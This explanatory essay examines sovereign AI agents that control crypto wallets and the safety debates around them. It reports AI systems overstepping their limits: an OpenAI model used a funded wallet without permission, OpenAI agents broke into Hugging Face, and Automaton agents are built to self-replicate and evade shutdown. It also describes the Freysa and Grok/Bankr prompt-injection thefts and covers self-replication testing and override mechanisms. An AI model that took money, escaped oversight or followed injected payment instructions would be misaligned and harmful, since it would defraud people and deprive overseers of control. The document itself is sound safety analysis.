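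Even an agent with plenty of money would depend on a few companies if only they sold access to good models. Open-weight models address this more directly than money does, because anyone can download and run them. Nous Research is best known for its open-weight models. It has also developed DisTrO, a method for training models on computers connected by ordinary internet links, so training does not require a single company's data centre. Its more recent *Hermes Agent* lets people run an agent on their own machines with a model of their choice.

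Much of the decentralised AI movement wants this kind of control for users. a16z crypto's *The race to own AI* argues that people should own a share of the networks they use, and *Agency by design*, also from a16z crypto, asks whether users can check what an agent has done and revoke its permissions. Ethereum's *ERC-7857* even treats agents themselves as property, as tokens that people can own.

Someone who dislikes what Hermes Agent is doing can change its model, edit its code or turn it off. She would not have that control over a sovereign agent. If it used the same open model inside a TEE, she could download the weights and start her own agent, but she could not change or stop the one already running.

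## Safety objections and the replies to them

### Harm that nobody can stop or reverse

An agent that nobody can switch off is more dangerous if it also has money that nobody can freeze. Marino and Juels (2026) set out this objection in detail in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. Juels does not oppose the technology. He co-wrote DelegaTEE with Miller, and both belong to IC3.

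Marino and Juels identify four differences between giving an agent cryptocurrency and giving it a bank account. A bank or a government can freeze an account, but no single party controls a blockchain (sovereignty). Banks can often reverse a mistaken payment, whereas blockchain payments and smart contract code are permanent (immutability). Banks must identify their customers, while a blockchain address requires only a key (pseudonymity). A smart contract pays out automatically once someone meets its conditions, so strangers can do business without trusting each other (trustless transactions).

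In Marino and Juels's main example, a developer tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and it launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can remove the contract, so it may keep taking victims' money even after somebody shuts down the agent. Marino and Juels call this danger autonomy. Investigators may also be unable to trace the contract to the agent, which leaves the agent free to launch more (anonymity). The agent could then spend its profits on another contract that offers a bounty for a crime. Accomplices who would not trust an unknown criminal to pay them could trust the contract (automaticity). Honest companies might sell the agent computing power without knowing their customer is an AI.

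Most of this would be just as bad if the developer had kept a copy of the agent's private key, since the pyramid scheme and the bounty would be equally permanent. But she could use the key to take away whatever the agent had not yet spent. The argument therefore counts against any agent with unsupervised access to a wallet, and sole control makes the problem worse because nobody else can confiscate the proceeds.

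Marino and Juels overstate their point when they write that blockchain accounts can never be frozen. They also write that the companies behind the major stablecoins, tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar, can freeze funds. Websites that use the x402 standard charge agents in stablecoins, so an agent that buys its computing this way has to hold money that a company can freeze.

They acknowledge several other objections to their view. Exchanges can identify customers who convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, the public ledger helps investigators, and some smart contracts include an escape hatch. Ethereum has rolled back its ledger at least once, though victims of an ordinary fraud can hardly expect that. They also accept that researchers may find ways to make agents safe enough to reduce the problem.

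Marino and Juels propose safeguards that include testing agents before they get access to a wallet, spending limits, payments that need several signatures, and kill switches in any contracts that agents write. Exchanges could watch for signs of agent activity, and stablecoin companies could ask for human approval of unusual payments, although an agent might trick the person approving them. Marino and Juels warn that many of these safeguards must be in place before the agent gets the money. This leaves much of the work to the people who launch agents.

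### Who can switch it off?

Hu and Rong are more concerned with override power, the practical ability of some identifiable party to stop, change or end a running system. An agent on a rented cloud server may act for months without instructions, but the cloud company can end it at any moment, so it has autonomy without sovereignty. A simple program that follows fixed rules on a blockchain has little autonomy but may be almost impossible to stop.

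"Infrastructural hardness" means how strongly the underlying machines and networks resist attempts to override an agent. An agent is harder to override if it runs on many independent machines, holds its own keys, and has enough money to survive the loss of a supplier. It is also harder to override if nobody can alter its code, or if changes to the underlying network need wide agreement.

Only two of these difficulties applied to @tee_hee_he. For seven days it held its own credentials and its makers could not alter its code. But it ran on one machine and had no income to pay for its model, so its makers could still shut it down. If it had started posting libel, they could not have corrected it and would have had to let it continue or shut it down.

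Hu and Rong's main worry is that accountability "systematically evaporates" through the layers of infrastructure an agent runs on. Suppose an agent on rented machines cheats Clara out of $5,000. The cable company carries encrypted traffic it cannot read. The validators, who confirm blockchain transactions, process any valid payment. The person renting out the machine cannot see inside the TEE, and the chip maker cannot access a processor it has sold. Clara cannot sue the agent either, because it is not a legal person.

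Somebody who cannot see what a machine is doing can still unplug it. A court that knows which machine runs the agent could order the owner to unplug it. Hu and Rong say that validators who refuse particular transactions break the rules and face penalties, but validators have more discretion in practice. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* explains that a payment on Ethereum can get stuck if the parties assembling the blocks refuse it.

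Clara could also sue whoever launched the agent, since people can be liable for releasing something they cannot recall. But a lawsuit would help her little if the launcher were anonymous or bankrupt, and winning it would not stop the agent.

The agents usually described as sovereign probably all have an off switch. Spore.fun's agents depend on servers and outside services that other people run, although Hu and Rong place Spore.fun near the top of their scale and write that even its developers cannot terminate its agents. The makers of EigenCloud's AI cartoonist keep the power to override it until they renounce ownership. EigenCloud's *Sovra*, the roadmap for the cartoonist, lists that step as still to come, along with having the agent pay for its own computing and giving it ownership of its Twitter account and all its assets.

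*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why money alone cannot keep an agent running. However much the agent has in its wallet, it stops when its host shuts down the machine. To keep running regardless, it would have to start new copies faster than people take them down. Even then, a line of agents that begins with one copy and multiplies twice as fast as people remove it would have a 50% chance of dying out in the simplest model, where every copy has the same constant chance of multiplying or being removed.

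### Talking an agent out of its money

A TEE can keep thieves from stealing an agent's private key, but it doesn't stop the agent from using the key foolishly.

Freysa was a game built around an AI agent with a wallet. Its makers released it on 22 November 2024 with an instruction never to give away its money, and invited the public to pay to send it messages that might get it to do so. The first message cost $10, the price rose by 0.78% with each further message, and 70% of the fees went into the prize. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players made 482 attempts before one of them won. The winner misled the model about what its payment function did and then offered a donation. The model tried to accept the donation and paid out the whole prize.

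The model resisted 481 times, but then lost all its money through one mistake. Publishing the code did not prevent this, although Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, notes that anybody could inspect both the code and the model's instructions. An attestation would have confirmed that the published program was running, but that program paid whenever the model called the payment function.

OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024) classifies the incident as harm to property, which seems harsh for a game whose makers invited people to win the money. The loss in May 2026 from a wallet tied to Grok, the chatbot on X, was more serious. Bankr, a crypto service, creates a wallet for each X account that interacts with it, and its bot carries out payment instructions that the account posts. An attacker asked Grok to translate an encoded message. Grok's public reply contained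 a payment instruction, and Bankr's bot carried it out.

The attacker received 3 billion DRB tokens, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) adds that the attacker had reportedly first sent the wallet a Bankr membership token, which CryptoSlate believes expanded what the wallet could do. Nobody stole a private key, and a TEE that held the key and accepted the bot's requests would have signed the same payment.

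A Bankr developer said that 80% of the funds came back, and that an earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the team left out that protection when it rewrote the software. Bankr has since added a stronger block, which it could do because it still controlled the bot. If the bot had run under rules that nobody could change, the flaw would have remained for the next attacker. Such rules protect an agent's money from a dishonest developer, but they also prevent anyone from repairing the agent.

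The best reply is to put limits in ordinary code, which an attacker can't change by persuading the agent. CryptoSlate recommends lists of approved recipients and caps on spending. Both are compatible with sole control, because they give no person power over the agent. Suppose Γ, Austgen and colleagues' rule for what a private key may sign, allows only payments that keep the day's total at or below $100. An attacker who completely fools an agent with $10,000 would then need 100 days to empty its wallet.

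The cap would also stop an honest agent from paying a $150 hosting bill in one go. If nobody can intervene during those 100 days, the attacker still ends up with all the money.

### Distance from human correction

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced Automaton, open-source software for agents that must earn money to keep running. Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's readme, says of such an agent, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."

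On its first run, an Automaton creates an Ethereum wallet and starts working on an instruction from its creator. It pays for servers and language models through Conway Cloud. When its money runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks, and it stops when the money runs out. It can rewrite most of its own code. A successful Automaton can also rent another server, put money in a new wallet and start a copy with instructions of its own.

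Two days after the announcement, Vitalik Buterin replied on X, "Lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs is not a good thing". For example, someone who dislikes a cartoon from an ordinary chatbot can say so at once and get another, but an Automaton selling cartoons might learn only that sales had fallen, and its creator might not be watching. According to ForkLog, Buterin argued that the longer feedback distance produces "slop" instead of useful work for now, but raises the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome" once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous.

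The closest thing to an answer from Wen is in the readme, which says the agent can survive only by doing honest work that others pay for voluntarily. That would make customers a source of correction. The readme also gives every Automaton three laws that it cannot edit and must pass on to its copies. The first forbids it from ever harming people, even to save itself. The second requires it to earn its living by creating real value. The third forbids it from deceiving anyone and lets its creator audit every change it makes.

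Neither part is very reassuring. Victims of a pyramid scheme also pay voluntarily until they discover the fraud. The software can protect the text of the laws, but it cannot guarantee that a language model obeys them. Freysa's instructions also described its rule as unchangeable. The readme says that a nearly bankrupt Automaton is "Seeking any path to revenue", which is when it would have the most reason to break the laws. It adds that selection pressure determines which lines of copies survive. If agents that bend the laws earn more, they can afford more copies.

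In *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, Christopher (2026) reports a defence from the developer Nader Dabit, who argued that experimentation has always been the spirit of crypto. Christopher shares Buterin's concern but wants more such experiments in controlled settings. That is reasonable, but somebody can stop an experiment in a controlled setting, so Buterin would get most of what he asked for.

Buterin's position is also in tension with a change to Ethereum that he promoted the same day, which would get valid transactions into blocks even if the parties assembling the blocks refused to include them. He wants the change to protect people from censorship, but it would protect an agent's payments equally well.

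For now, an Automaton is less independent than the announcement suggested. It relies on Conway Cloud for servers and mostly uses commercial models, so Conway Research could presumably cut it off.

### What it costs to keep some control

@tee_hee_he's makers set a timer to return the credentials to them after seven days. This limited how long they were locked out, but it would not have helped them fix a problem on the second day. A shorter timer would have let them step in sooner, but the agent would have been independent for less time.

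ERC-8181, a proposed Ethereum standard, would let people act when something goes wrong instead of waiting for a set date. *The Agent That Owns Itself* (Antoine, 2026) describes how a developer names a recovery nominee in advance, who can step in if the agent starts wasting its money. This is faster, but it makes the agent's ownership of itself depend on the nominee's consent. Anyone who steals the nominee's key can also override the agent.

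Owners can also limit their losses. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes a wallet on the TON blockchain that an owner funds for an agent while keeping her main savings elsewhere. The agent can lose only what she deposited, though it may spend all of it before she reacts. This arrangement gives up nearly all of the agent's sovereignty, since its money is an allowance from its owner, but that doesn't matter to someone who just wants an agent to buy things for her.

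Shared control limits an agent's sovereignty the least, because Hu and Rong's definition rules out only override by a single party. Suppose five people hold keys and any three of them together can stop an agent. The agent still counts as sovereign because no one can stop it alone, but three keyholders could stop it within minutes.

Three of the signers might conspire to take the money. The rule for changing an agent's permissions (β in the earlier notation) could prevent this by letting three signatures freeze the wallet or refund depositors, but never send money anywhere else. EigenCloud plans another protection for Sovra, a delay before upgrades take effect. The delay would give outsiders time to object, but it would also slow urgent repairs.

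Supporters of decentralisation may dislike having to trust the five people who can stop the agent but can't take its money. Hu and Rong leave open whether a system can tell legitimate intervention from illegitimate without bringing back trusted intermediaries. For an agent holding other people's money, trusting the five seems a small concession. None of these arrangements can recover what the agent has already spent.

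### Can agents support themselves yet?

How urgent all this is depends on whether agents can keep themselves running. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding if

E[R] ≥ C,

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is the cost of models, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. It would have broken even only if each post cost ten cents or less. Tests suggest that agents can cover their costs on a range of tasks, but Qu and colleagues point out that most of these tests use single, isolated tasks, which is much easier than running a business in a changing market.

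The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models could copy themselves across the internet. *RepliBench* tested five leading models on 86 tasks and concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat. The models could rent cloud servers and copy model files past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that several of these skills had improved by the third quarter of 2025, though only in simplified, controlled settings. Those results are more than a year old, and models have become far more capable since.

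On 30 September 2026 the president of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) uses this attack to show that AI agents have already broken out of their confinement and into other systems, though in October he still considered full escape hypothetical.

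*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports another incident, in which an OpenAI research model needed to pay fees while testing a trading app in June. It failed to get free tokens, so it used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens came from a test network and had little real value. The model was trying to finish its task, and there is no sign that it was trying to keep itself running. But the incident fits Marino and Juels' warning that agents may take money to achieve ordinary goals.

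An agent might not need money to run, in which case keeping wallets away from it would not stop it. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus, built by university and industry researchers, that runs its AI model on the computers it infects.

Identity checks remain one of the main obstacles for agents that do cover their own costs, and Qu and colleagues expect platforms to keep using these checks against automated accounts. Conway Cloud removes that obstacle for computing by renting servers and models to anyone who pays in stablecoins, without checking their identity. Christopher cautioned in February that nobody had yet verified whether it could do so at a meaningful scale.
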